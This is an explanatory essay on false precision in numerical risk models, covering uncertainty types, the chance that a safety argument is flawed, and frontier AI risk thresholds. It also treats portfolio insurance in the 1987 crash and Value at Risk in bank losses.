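# False precision in numerical risk models for new technologies

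## What a risk number claims and how it can claim too much

A numerical risk model uses data and assumptions to estimate the probability or likely size of a future loss. Banks use such models to decide how much they can afford to lose in a day's trading. Nuclear regulators use them to judge whether a reactor is safe enough to run, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to consider them when deciding whether to release a system. The estimates are often more exact than the evidence allows, a fault called false precision. Estimates for new technologies are especially prone to it because the people who need them have seldom seen the technology go wrong.

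A risk figure can be precise, meaning finely stated, without being accurate, meaning close to the truth. "One serious accident in 17,300 years" is precise, but it may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A vaguer estimate, "somewhere between one in 1,000 years and one in 100,000", is quite possibly right. False precision does harm when readers mistake it for accuracy and leave a smaller safety margin than they would have left with the vaguer estimate.

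### Chance and ignorance

Engineers divide uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training lecture, illustrates the difference with a relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is a matter of chance, while its true failure rate is a fact that analysts know only roughly. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offers a practical test, which classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model. The classification therefore depends on the question being asked. For example, the growth of a crack in a weld depends on the metal's copper content and the shape of the flaw. Those conditions are a matter of chance for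 a weld picked at random, but an inspector could in principle measure them for a particular weld.

A single probability combines uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and doesn't show how much of each it contains. If thousands of tosses have shown one coin to be fair, and a second coin's bias could be anything, the sensible probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. But the probability of ten heads in a row is one in 1,024 for the fair coin and, if every bias is equally likely, one in 11 for the second.

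Two failure rates can look equally precise when one is much less certain than the other. In industry data from 2015 given in the NRC lecture, explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials (0.42 per cent) and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452 (0.28 per cent). A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.32 per cent for the generators, but from about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent for the valves. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, argue that engineers should not give a failure probability as a single number when the data are as poor as the valve data or worse.

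In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a related distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. Measurement needs a group of similar cases. An insurer with thousands of houses on its books knows roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group, because the situation is too nearly unique. Knight sorted probabilities into those that follow from the set-up (dice), those that come from statistics (fires), and mere estimates (the factory). An estimate is easy to mistake for the other kinds because it takes the same form. The manufacturer's "three chances in four" is a ratio, like the insurer's, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability.

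Knight held that the categories shade into each other, since no group of cases is perfectly uniform and almost every case has some comparison. He did not conclude that people should stop estimating. He thought that someone facing a single isolated decision forms an opinion of the odds and acts on it, and that it makes no practical difference whether those odds are measurable. Modern regulators mostly use "risk" differently, for the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, whether or not anyone can measure it. The word has that sense from here on.

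### Terms for models and thresholds

Model risk is the chance of loss or harm because a model is wrong or is used wrongly. In 2011, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warned of decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced it in April 2026, defines model risk more loosely but also covers misuse, so a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

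The tail of a probability distribution is the set of rare, extreme outcomes at its end. Dependence is the tendency of events to happen together, which makes joint failure more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. Backtesting means checking a model's past predictions against what happened. If a bank's model gives a 1 per cent chance of losing more than some amount on a given day, the bank should see about ten such losses in 1,000 days, and forty would be a reason to distrust the model. Backtesting works well in the middle of a distribution but badly in the tail, where there may be no events to count.

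Frontier AI safety frameworks are rules that developers of the most capable AI models publish for what they will do when their models become dangerous in stated ways. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is instead a stated probability and size of harm that a developer must not exceed. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite a well-known example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier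 to evaluate, so they recommend that risk estimates inform AI decisions but not determine them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

There is a general reason to distrust very small probabilities, such as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the probability an expert calculates for a catastrophe is conditional on the calculation, and everything it depends on, being right.

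Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can come about in two mutually exclusive ways:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Writing P(X|A) for "the probability of X given A" turns the line above into:

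P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument looks very solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe remains unlikely, at one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if engineers reduced the stated figure to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1 per cent. The same correction would hardly change a stated risk of 10 per cent, so the formula matters mainly for tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

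When a stated risk is already close to zero, practically any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that doubt about an argument could also mean the true risk is lower than stated. Their answer seems right, provided there is some conceivable way for the catastrophe to happen. They accept this condition, noting that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. Tiny probabilities are not suspect in themselves. Lotteries depend on them, and the people who calculate lottery odds also built the mechanism that produces them.

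The formula follows from elementary probability theory, but its inputs are uncertain, especially P(not A). Ord and colleagues estimate it from the rate at which journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, and a statistical model gave a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. But the rate is for biomedical papers, and whether the safety case for a new machine belongs in the same group is the kind of question Knight thought had no good answer.

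A finer method is to ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate and whether the arithmetic is correct. Ord and colleagues apply this to a 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. Physicists had put the chance that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the risk the analysis reported. The analysis was flawed because it relied on the Earth's having survived natural collisions so far, and nobody would be alive to observe the outcome on a planet that had been destroyed. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their repaired argument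 put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless as far as anyone can tell.

P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to give it. The "one in a million" in the worked example therefore rests on two guesses, and quoting it as a finding would also be false precision. The example supports only the weaker claim that the total probability can't be lower than the second term, P(X|not A)P(not A). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. The figure may fairly describe how firmly accepted physics rules out the event, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility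 that the physics, or its application, is mistaken.

Additional arguments help if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and a colleague took a similar approach in their published safety analysis, which gave no probability of disaster. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

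### Four sources of error that new technologies make worse

A technology a few years old has too short a record to support a very low failure rate from experience alone. If something has run n times without failing, a rough statistical rule puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate at 3/n. To support aviation's one-in-a-billion figure this way, a fleet would need three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data on past AI incidents, so estimates must depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Borrowing data from similar systems helps less than it appears to. According to the NRC lecture, pooling data makes the estimate more precise for the whole population of plants, but not necessarily for the plant under study.

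Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by splitting it into steps and combining their probabilities. If analysts leave out a possible accident, it adds nothing to the total risk. The NRC calls the uncertainty from such omissions "completeness uncertainty", and its examples include sabotage, design errors and newly recognised hazards.

A risk estimate can be falsely precise even with error bars, because a range calculated from a model covers errors in the model's inputs but not mechanisms the model leaves out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because their model omitted the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactive heating was unknown at the time, and the modern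 figure is about 4.5 billion years.

A risk estimate can be too low if it treats related failures as independent. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from bad fuel in a shared supply, which stops both at once. The chance of losing both is then roughly one in 1,000. The NRC's glossary of risk terms calls this kind of joint failure a common-cause failure and gives bad fuel oil as an example.

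Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that ignorance can make failures dependent even when no physical link connects them. If nobody knows the true failure rate of a new component, one failure is evidence that the rate is high, and therefore that other components of the same type will fail too. The coin of unknown bias gave long runs of heads for the same reason. Models can also be dependent. The Federal Reserve tells banks to watch for shared assumptions, data and methods that could throw off several models at once. Ten models that agree because they share an assumption provide much less evidence than ten that agree independently.

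When people act on a risk model, they can change the risk it describes. Traders following the same model may all sell at once, and managers reassured by a low figure may take on more risk. Backtesting gives little warning of this because it uses data from before people adapted to the model.

A hard limit also tempts companies to work on the estimate instead of the risk. Koessler and colleagues expect AI risk thresholds to create an incentive for artificially low estimates, since the estimates are subjective enough for companies to reach the answer they want. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of a scenario. Their argument rests on the incentive, which is clear, and not on any documented case of an AI developer doing this.

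### Why use numbers at all

Replacing an imprecise figure with the word "unlikely" doesn't remove the need to decide whether to go ahead. A company that releases an AI model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment that compares AI with the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, acknowledges that the probabilities in such cases are imprecise and contested, but argues that there is no alternative to working with them when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

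Stating a risk as a number lets other people dispute it. Two officials who both call a risk "low" may differ by a factor of a hundred and never find out, and experiments on verbal risk labels support this concern. Numbers also let people compare risks. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, which is obvious once somebody counts the deaths. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable.

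Stating a risk as a number also makes some errors detectable. Nobody can backtest a one in a billion catastrophe, but a model that yields such a figure will often also yield rates for smaller, more common accidents, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking those rates against the record. Their own correction can show that "one in a billion" is too confident by a factor of a thousand, but it can't be applied to a verbal estimate such as "extremely unlikely".

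## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a trading method that pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, developed it and sold it through their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates. A client chose a minimum value for its portfolio, and a formula set how much stock to hold at each market level to keep the portfolio from ending up below it. The formula assumed that the client's own trading could not affect share prices. By October 1987 investors were managing at least $60 billion of shares this way. On 19 October the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall on record. People still dispute how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused.

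### Imitating a put option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date. Someone who owns a share and a put with a fixed price of 100 will have at least 100 on that date, however far the share falls. Leland and Rubinstein's clients did not buy puts. They imitated them by trading, using the option-pricing model that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Ignoring dividends, the model implies that

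share + put = S × N(d₁) + K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. Here S is the share price, K the fixed price, r the interest rate, T the time left in years and σ the volatility, meaning how much the share price typically varies over a year. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The left side is what the client wants. The right side is something anyone can hold, namely N(d₁) of a share and the rest in cash or bonds.

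But N(d₁) changes whenever the share price does. For a share priced at 100, with a floor of 100 in a year's time, an interest rate of 5 per cent and a volatility of 16 per cent, the formula gives a holding of 0.65 of a share. If the price drops to 90 the next day, the required holding falls to 0.40, so the client has to sell stock worth nearly a quarter of the portfolio. When prices rise again, the client buys back. Most insurers traded futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because they were quicker and cheaper to sell than hundreds of separate stocks.

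The imitation matches a real put only if the client can trade continuously at every price on the way down, volatility stays near the figure in the formula, and the client's sales are too small to move the price. In the example, the put costs about 4 if volatility is 16 per cent and 7.5 if it is 25 per cent. A client who buys a real put pays once and passes the risk of a change in volatility to the seller, but a client who imitates one keeps that risk.

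A scheme simpler than the actual product illustrates the need for continuous trading. Suppose an investor has 100 in assets and wants a floor of 90. The difference of 10 is the cushion. The investor must hold stock worth five times the cushion, so 50 goes in stock and 50 in cash. If the market falls 10 per cent, the stock is worth 45 and total assets are 95. The cushion is now 5, so the investor can hold only 25 in stock and has to sell 20.

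If prices fall in steps of 1 per cent and the investor sells after each one, a total fall of 22.6 per cent leaves about 92.7, which is above the floor of 90. If the same fall happens in one jump, the stock drops from 50 to 38.7 before the investor can sell any, leaving 88.7. With a multiple of five, the floor holds for a jump of up to one fifth, and the Dow lost more than that on 19 October. The investor's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the floor depended on the assumption that there would be time to sell.

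### What the insurers sold

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, spent two months reconstructing the crash from trading records. It estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of 1987. Pension fund managers who adopted the insurance typically bought more stock because they thought they could sell quickly if prices fell sharply. The growth in insured assets was too recent for any backtest to capture its effects.

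The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after bad trade figures and a tax bill that threatened takeovers. By Friday's close it was down about 10 per cent. Under a typical insurance model, a fall of that size required selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio, which meant at least $12 billion of sales. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion by then. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

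Other traders could anticipate the insurers' sales, and according to the Brady Commission, some sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday the insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the price of a futures contract and the price of the shares behind it, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of stock directly. One institution did so in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. Financial History (2018) identifies it as General Motors' pension fund, with Wells Fargo Investment Advisors placing the orders. After about 2 p.m., delays in the stock exchange's order system made arbitrage impractical, so it no longer kept futures and share prices in line. Futures on the S&P 500,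 a broad share index, ended the day down 29 per cent.

The Commission estimated that the insurers' formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over these few days. It blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each investor could have sold easily alone, and had planned on that basis, but they all needed to sell at once. The standard model could not represent this form of dependence because it treated price movements as coming from outside, when its users' own trades were helping to move prices.

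### The case against a cascade

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) rejected what it called the cascade theory, in which portfolio insurers' sales lower the futures price, arbitrage lowers share prices, and lower share prices force the insurers to sell again. The CFTC had a stake in the question because critics were blaming the futures market, which it supervised. But it had good data, and its arguments deserve an answer.

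The two bodies hardly differed on how much the insurers sold. The Brady Commission's best-known figure for their share of futures volume on 19 October, over 40 per cent, excludes trading by "locals", the market makers on the exchange floor. The Commission's tables show the insurers selling 34,446 contracts out of 162,022, or 21 per cent of all volume. The CFTC counted 32,700 contracts sold by institutions hedging their portfolios, or 20 per cent of volume, and classed nearly 80 per cent of those sales as portfolio insurance. The insurers' share was about 16, 21 or over 40 per cent, depending on who counts as an insurer and whose trades are included in the total.

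The CFTC's main evidence against a cascade was the timing, since a cascade should have made prices fall fastest when insurers were selling most. The heaviest hedge selling came between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., while futures prices were rising. Prices plunged after 2:30 p.m., by which time arbitrage had dwindled and the portfolio insurer selling the most stock had stopped. Part of the huge gap between futures and share prices early that morning arose because the published index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened. A single mutual fund group that was not following portfolio insurance accounted for about a third of stock exchange volume in the first half hour.

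The CFTC also argued that a fall caused by trading mechanics should soon reverse, and this one did not. The Dow lost 508 points on the day of the crash, and a week later it stood only 55 points above that day's close. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

These points are strong evidence against a tight mechanical spiral, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that insurance made the crash worse. Traders who sold because they expected the insurers to sell would not appear in the insurers' half-hourly totals. A given sale also moves the price more once arbitrageurs and other buyers have withdrawn, as they had by mid-afternoon. The CFTC acknowledged a "significant overhang" of insurance selling on Monday morning, and wrote that persistent selling by insurers eventually strained the futures market's ability to absorb it. The lack of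 a rebound does not prove that mechanical selling played no part in the fall, since a crash can persuade people that shares are riskier than they had thought.

On Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading index futures from about 12:15 to 1:05 p.m., which shut out most of the insurers. The Brady Commission reported that the Dow rose 125 points in the 45 minutes after futures trading stopped and lost almost 100 in the half hour after it resumed. We would expect this if the insurers were pushing prices down. But companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares around the same time, which the CFTC gives as part of the reason for the rise.

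The CFTC's interviews also show that the insurers followed their programs less mechanically than the theory assumes. One fund stopped selling futures around noon on Monday because prices were so poor, even though its program called for more selling. Another manager sold until it reached the exchange's position limit, and a large client then abandoned the program. If all the insurers had followed their formulas, they would have sold several times as much.

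### How much could $6 billion do?

On Monday, portfolio insurers sold roughly $6 billion of stock and futures, or 0.2 per cent of the value of a market worth about $3 trillion. Whether those sales could matter depends on how far a sale of a given size moves prices.

Suppose some outside event lowers the market by d, and that the insurers' reaction to any fall lowers it again by a fraction g of that fall. The second fall causes a third, and so on. The total is

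d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g)

provided g is less than one. With $60 billion of insured shares and sales of 20 per cent for every 10 per cent fall, the insurers have to sell about $1.2 billion for each 1 per cent the market drops. The conventional view among economists was that selling 1 per cent of the whole market, about $30 billion, would lower prices by less than 1 per cent. On that view g is below 0.04, and an outside shock of 10 per cent grows to 10.4 per cent at most. If sales move prices ten times as much as that, g is 0.4 and the same shock grows to 16.7 per cent. At 25 times, g reaches one and the series has no limit, so the fall would stop only when the insurers ran out of stock or ignored their models.

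This sketch leaves out bargain hunters, who would make the fall smaller, and traders selling ahead of the insurers, who would make it larger. It does show where the disagreement lies. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) examined five crashes, including this one, and estimated that large sales move prices much more than the conventional view implies. In a later version, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) still write that there has been no compelling quantitative explanation for the small size of the sales in such crashes. Albert Kyle had worked on the Brady Commission's staff, so their work is not an entirely independent second opinion.

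The economist Robert Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, doubted that the invention of portfolio insurance mattered so much. He had sent questionnaires to investors straight after the crash. Only 5.5 per cent of the institutions that replied used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 per cent had some kind of stop-loss policy, a rule for selling when losses reach a set level, as did about 10 per cent of wealthy individuals. Selling as prices fall is an old habit, so perhaps the insurers' clients would have sold anyway. Leland had pointed out in 1980 that rules of thumb such as "run with your winners, cut your losses" come close to his optimal strategy.

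Shiller thought investors' state of mind was a better explanation. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before 19 October. When prices dropped, many assumed that another such crash had begun. None of 605 individuals and only three of 284 institutions mentioned the takeover tax bill that the Brady Commission had named as a trigger.

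The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread, though people who have just lived through a crash may exaggerate how much they had expected one to worry about beforehand. It is weaker evidence about the portfolio insurers, because it gives a small fund the same weight as General Motors' pension fund, while the effect on prices depends on how much each one sells. Fischer Black, the co-author of the option-pricing model, noted in 1988 that the few very large sellers on 19 October all seemed to be using strategies that involve selling after a fall. Shiller's stop-loss investors would also have fed this kind of spiral, which strengthens the case for feedback but makes portfolio insurance a smaller part of it.

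The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, took a middle position. In a passage that Shiller quotes, it found that futures trading and the strategies built on it were not the sole cause of the crash but were "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines". That seems about right. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) goes much further and calls the crash a direct consequence of unwarranted trust in the Black–Scholes theory of perfect replication. The evidence shows that this trust led investors to hold more stock than they could sell quickly, but not that shares would have held steady without it.

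### Did the insurance work?

Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, conceded that the crash had undermined two preconditions of every portfolio insurance program, low trading costs and continuous prices. He still reported that most programs met their minimum returns, although many did worse than expected. How well a program did probably depended more on how much it had hedged beforehand than on how much it traded during the crash. Programs that were about half hedged probably did better than more aggressive ones.

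This is a fair defence of the results, but it rather weakens the case for portfolio insurance, which appealed to clients because they could hold plenty of stock and rely on selling it later. The clients who fared best seem to have been those who had already sold. Holding less stock gave them a margin of safety that did not depend on continuous trading.

The dispute over whether clients understood what they were buying outlasted the product. Bruce Jacobs, a rival money manager, accused Leland and Rubinstein's firm of overselling the strategy and failing to disclose its weaknesses. Writing for his own firm, Jacobs Levy Equity Management (2001), he put insured assets at $100 billion and said that Leland and Rubinstein had since admitted that insurance contributed to the crash. Fridson, in *Book Reviews*, treated it as an open question whether users were, or should have been, surprised. The name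 probably made misunderstanding more likely. Unlike an ordinary insurer, which pays claims out of its own reserves, a portfolio insurer had no reserves and relied on other investors to buy the client's shares.

The Brady Commission recommended "circuit breakers", or planned halts in trading. By 2017, the New York Stock Exchange paused trading after a fall of 7 or 13 per cent and closed for the day after a fall of 20 per cent (Fortune, 2017). A halt gives buyers time to appear, but it also prevents continuous trading through a crash, so anyone still relying on a synthetic put should expect periods when they cannot adjust their hedge.

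### A 27-standard-deviation day

Under the standard model, daily changes in the logarithm of a share price follow a normal distribution. A volatility of 20 per cent a year is about 1.26 per cent a day, because the model divides the annual figure by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, roughly 252. The 29 per cent drop in S&P futures is a change of −0.342 in the logarithm, or about 27 daily standard deviations. The probability of such a day under the normal distribution is around 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

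It is better to ask how likely such a fall is at some point in a century of over 25,000 trading days than on one particular day. Chandrashekaran (1998) argued this in an actuaries' newsletter, writing about the S&P index itself, which fell 20.5 per cent. Multiplying 10⁻¹⁶⁰ by 25,000 still gives a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵⁶.

The figure also depends heavily on volatility, which is uncertain. If volatility was 40 per cent rather than 20, the fall was 13.6 standard deviations and its probability was about 10⁻⁴². That is more than 10¹¹⁰ times the original figure, and neither probability measures how often markets crash.

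Such a number shows that the model is wrong about the tail. Suppose that before the crash somebody had put the chance that the model was wrong in this way at only one in a million, and had thought that a better model would allow one such crash in 25,000 days. The chance of seeing the crash on a given day because the standard model was wrong would then have been about 4 in 100 billion. That is so much larger than 10⁻¹⁶⁰ that after the crash even someone this trusting should have been practically certain that the model had failed. Ord and colleagues' formula would have justified the same distrust before the crash.

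The calculation does not show which assumption was wrong. Prices may jump suddenly, volatility may change, or the traders' own sales may move the market. Mathematicians began modelling feedback from hedging after the Brady report, and *Queueing Theoretic Approaches to Financial Price Fluctuations* suggests that this feedback matters less for pricing options than jumps and changing volatility do. In *Comments on the Market Crash*, Leland and Rubinstein wrote six months after the crash that anyone who blamed either a panic or a few large sellers had to strongly reject the standard model. They called for models that accounted for how trading works and the limited number of investors ready to buy at any one time.

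After the crash, option traders priced in a higher chance of large falls without waiting for a new theory. Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), in *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, estimated the probabilities implied by S&P 500 option prices. Post-crash prices implied that a fall of three standard deviations, about 36 per cent over a year, was some 10 times more likely than under the standard model, and that a fall of four, about 46 per cent, was some 100 times more likely. These "risk-neutral" probabilities overstate what traders expected, because they include the extra that people will pay for protection against disaster. *Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles Associated with the 1987 Market Crash* describes the change as dramatic and permanent.

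Even a corrected probability leaves out the size of the loss. *Valuing the Futures Market Clearinghouse's Default Exposure During the 1987 Crash* examines the clearing house, which guarantees futures trades and must pay if a trader cannot. Using option prices from just after the crash, it puts the tail probabilities at less than 2 per cent. Another jump was unlikely but would have been large and downward, and the probabilities did not show the clearing house's exposure to it.

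## Value at Risk and the bank losses of 2007–2012

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99 per cent VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Banks adopted VaR in the 1990s because it combined the risk of shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives in a single figure. Managers could compare that figure across trading desks, and regulators could use it to set capital, the money a bank must keep to absorb losses. In 2007 and the first half of 2008, the Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion, around half of it on mortgage securities that the bank counted as almost free of risk when it calculated VaR. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that had breached its VaR limit until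 the bank changed the model.

### Calculating VaR

The simplest method assumes that daily changes in a portfolio's value follow a normal distribution. For a $100 million portfolio with a volatility of 1 per cent a day,

VaR = V × z × σ = $100 million × 2.326 × 0.01 ≈ $2.33 million

Here V is the portfolio's value, σ its daily volatility and z the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability of 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent VaR, z is 1.645 and the VaR falls to $1.64 million. If each day's change is independent of the last, the bank can calculate a ten-day VaR by multiplying the one-day 99 per cent figure by the square root of ten, which gives $7.36 million.

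The result depends heavily on σ, which the bank has to estimate. If volatility is really 2 per cent, the portfolio will lose more than $2.33 million on about 12 per cent of days, or about 31 days a year instead of two or three.

Many banks avoid the normal distribution by using historical simulation. They work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 250 days, and take the loss that was exceeded on only 1 per cent of them. The second or third worst day largely determines the answer. Even if returns were normal and volatility never changed, a figure estimated this way would have a standard error of about 10 per cent, so the $2.33 million could easily come out as $1.9 million or $2.8 million.

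VaR does not measure how large losses are when they exceed it. Under the normal distribution, the example portfolio loses an average of $2.67 million on days when its loss exceeds its VaR. Another portfolio with the same VaR might lose $50 million on such days, especially if its owner has sold options or other insurance against rare events. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, the finance professor Philippe Jorion (2009) calls it a misconception to read VaR as the worst possible loss, since losses should exceed it regularly.

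Adding up the VaR of separate loans can also understate the VaR of the whole portfolio. Suppose a bank lends $10 million to each of two borrowers, and each has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The 99 per cent VaR of each loan is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one borrower defaults is 1 − 0.992², or 1.6 per cent, so the VaR of the two loans together is $10 million. If the bank had lent all $20 million to one of the borrowers, its VaR would have been zero. Most people would consider two loans safer, since splitting the money makes losing all $20 million far less likely. VaR can't understate the combined risk in this way when all the risks follow a joint normal distribution, but it can with loans and other assets that usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a great deal.

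### From an afternoon report to a capital rule

J.P. Morgan developed its version of VaR around 1990, when its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a short report every afternoon on how much the bank could lose over the next day. In 1994 the bank published the method free of charge as RiskMetrics, along with daily estimates of volatilities and correlations that other firms could use. RiskMetrics updated its estimate of volatility each day with the formula

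σ²(tomorrow) = 0.94 × σ²(today) + 0.06 × r²

where r is today's return. Recent days therefore count for much more than old ones. If estimated volatility is 1 per cent and the market then falls by 4 per cent, the new estimate is about 1.4 per cent. A bank that gives equal weight to each day of the past five years would raise its estimate only to about 1.01 per cent.

Regulators helped VaR to spread. GlobalCapital's *VAR* describes rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in January 1997, which required financial firms and large listed companies to report their market risk and allowed VaR as one of the methods. The Basel Committee, through which banking regulators agree international standards, had gone further in 1996 by letting banks use their own VaR models to set capital for their trading. The required capital was the higher of the previous day's VaR and at least three times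 the average VaR over the past 60 days. The Committee specified a ten-day 99 per cent VaR.

Chebyshev's inequality provides a mathematical argument for a multiplier of about three. It implies that a symmetrical distribution of any shape has at most a 1/(2k²) chance of a loss greater than k standard deviations. Setting this to 1 per cent gives k = 7.07, about three times the 2.326 for a normal distribution. The multiplier therefore protects a bank that assumes the wrong shape of distribution but estimates volatility correctly. It offers much less protection to a bank that gets volatility wrong, and none to a bank whose VaR is zero.

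Because banks with low VaR needed less capital, the Committee added a backtest with three zones. A bank counted its exceptions, the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its one-day 99 per cent VaR. A bank with up to four exceptions was in the green zone and kept a multiplier of three. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rose in steps from 3.4 to 3.85, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier was four.

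An accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, and a 0.03 per cent chance of ten or more. But a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone, with fewer than five, because a year of data contains so few exceptions. The test also treated a bank with no exceptions the same as one with the expected two or three, although a long run without exceptions is also evidence that a model is wrong.

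### Taleb against Jorion

Nassim Taleb, then known mainly as an options trader, attacked VaR in a 1996 interview with a derivatives magazine. Jorion, who had written a textbook on the subject, defended it in a reply. Taleb responded in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997) that they agreed on many core points and differed mainly in their conclusions. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to stop using it.

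Taleb objected to the "misplaced concreteness" of a single precise figure. He argued that volatility itself varies so much that the error in the estimate can be larger than the risk being measured. The problem is worse for rare losses and for portfolios of many securities, where the model has to estimate how all of them move together. He thought adding fatter tails after each crisis would not help much, because people adapt to the last crisis and the next one takes a different form.

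He also expected VaR to encourage poorly trained bankers to take risks with shareholders' money. After a disaster, it would give them an excuse, since they could show that they had followed the accepted method and that the loss was practically impossible according to the model.

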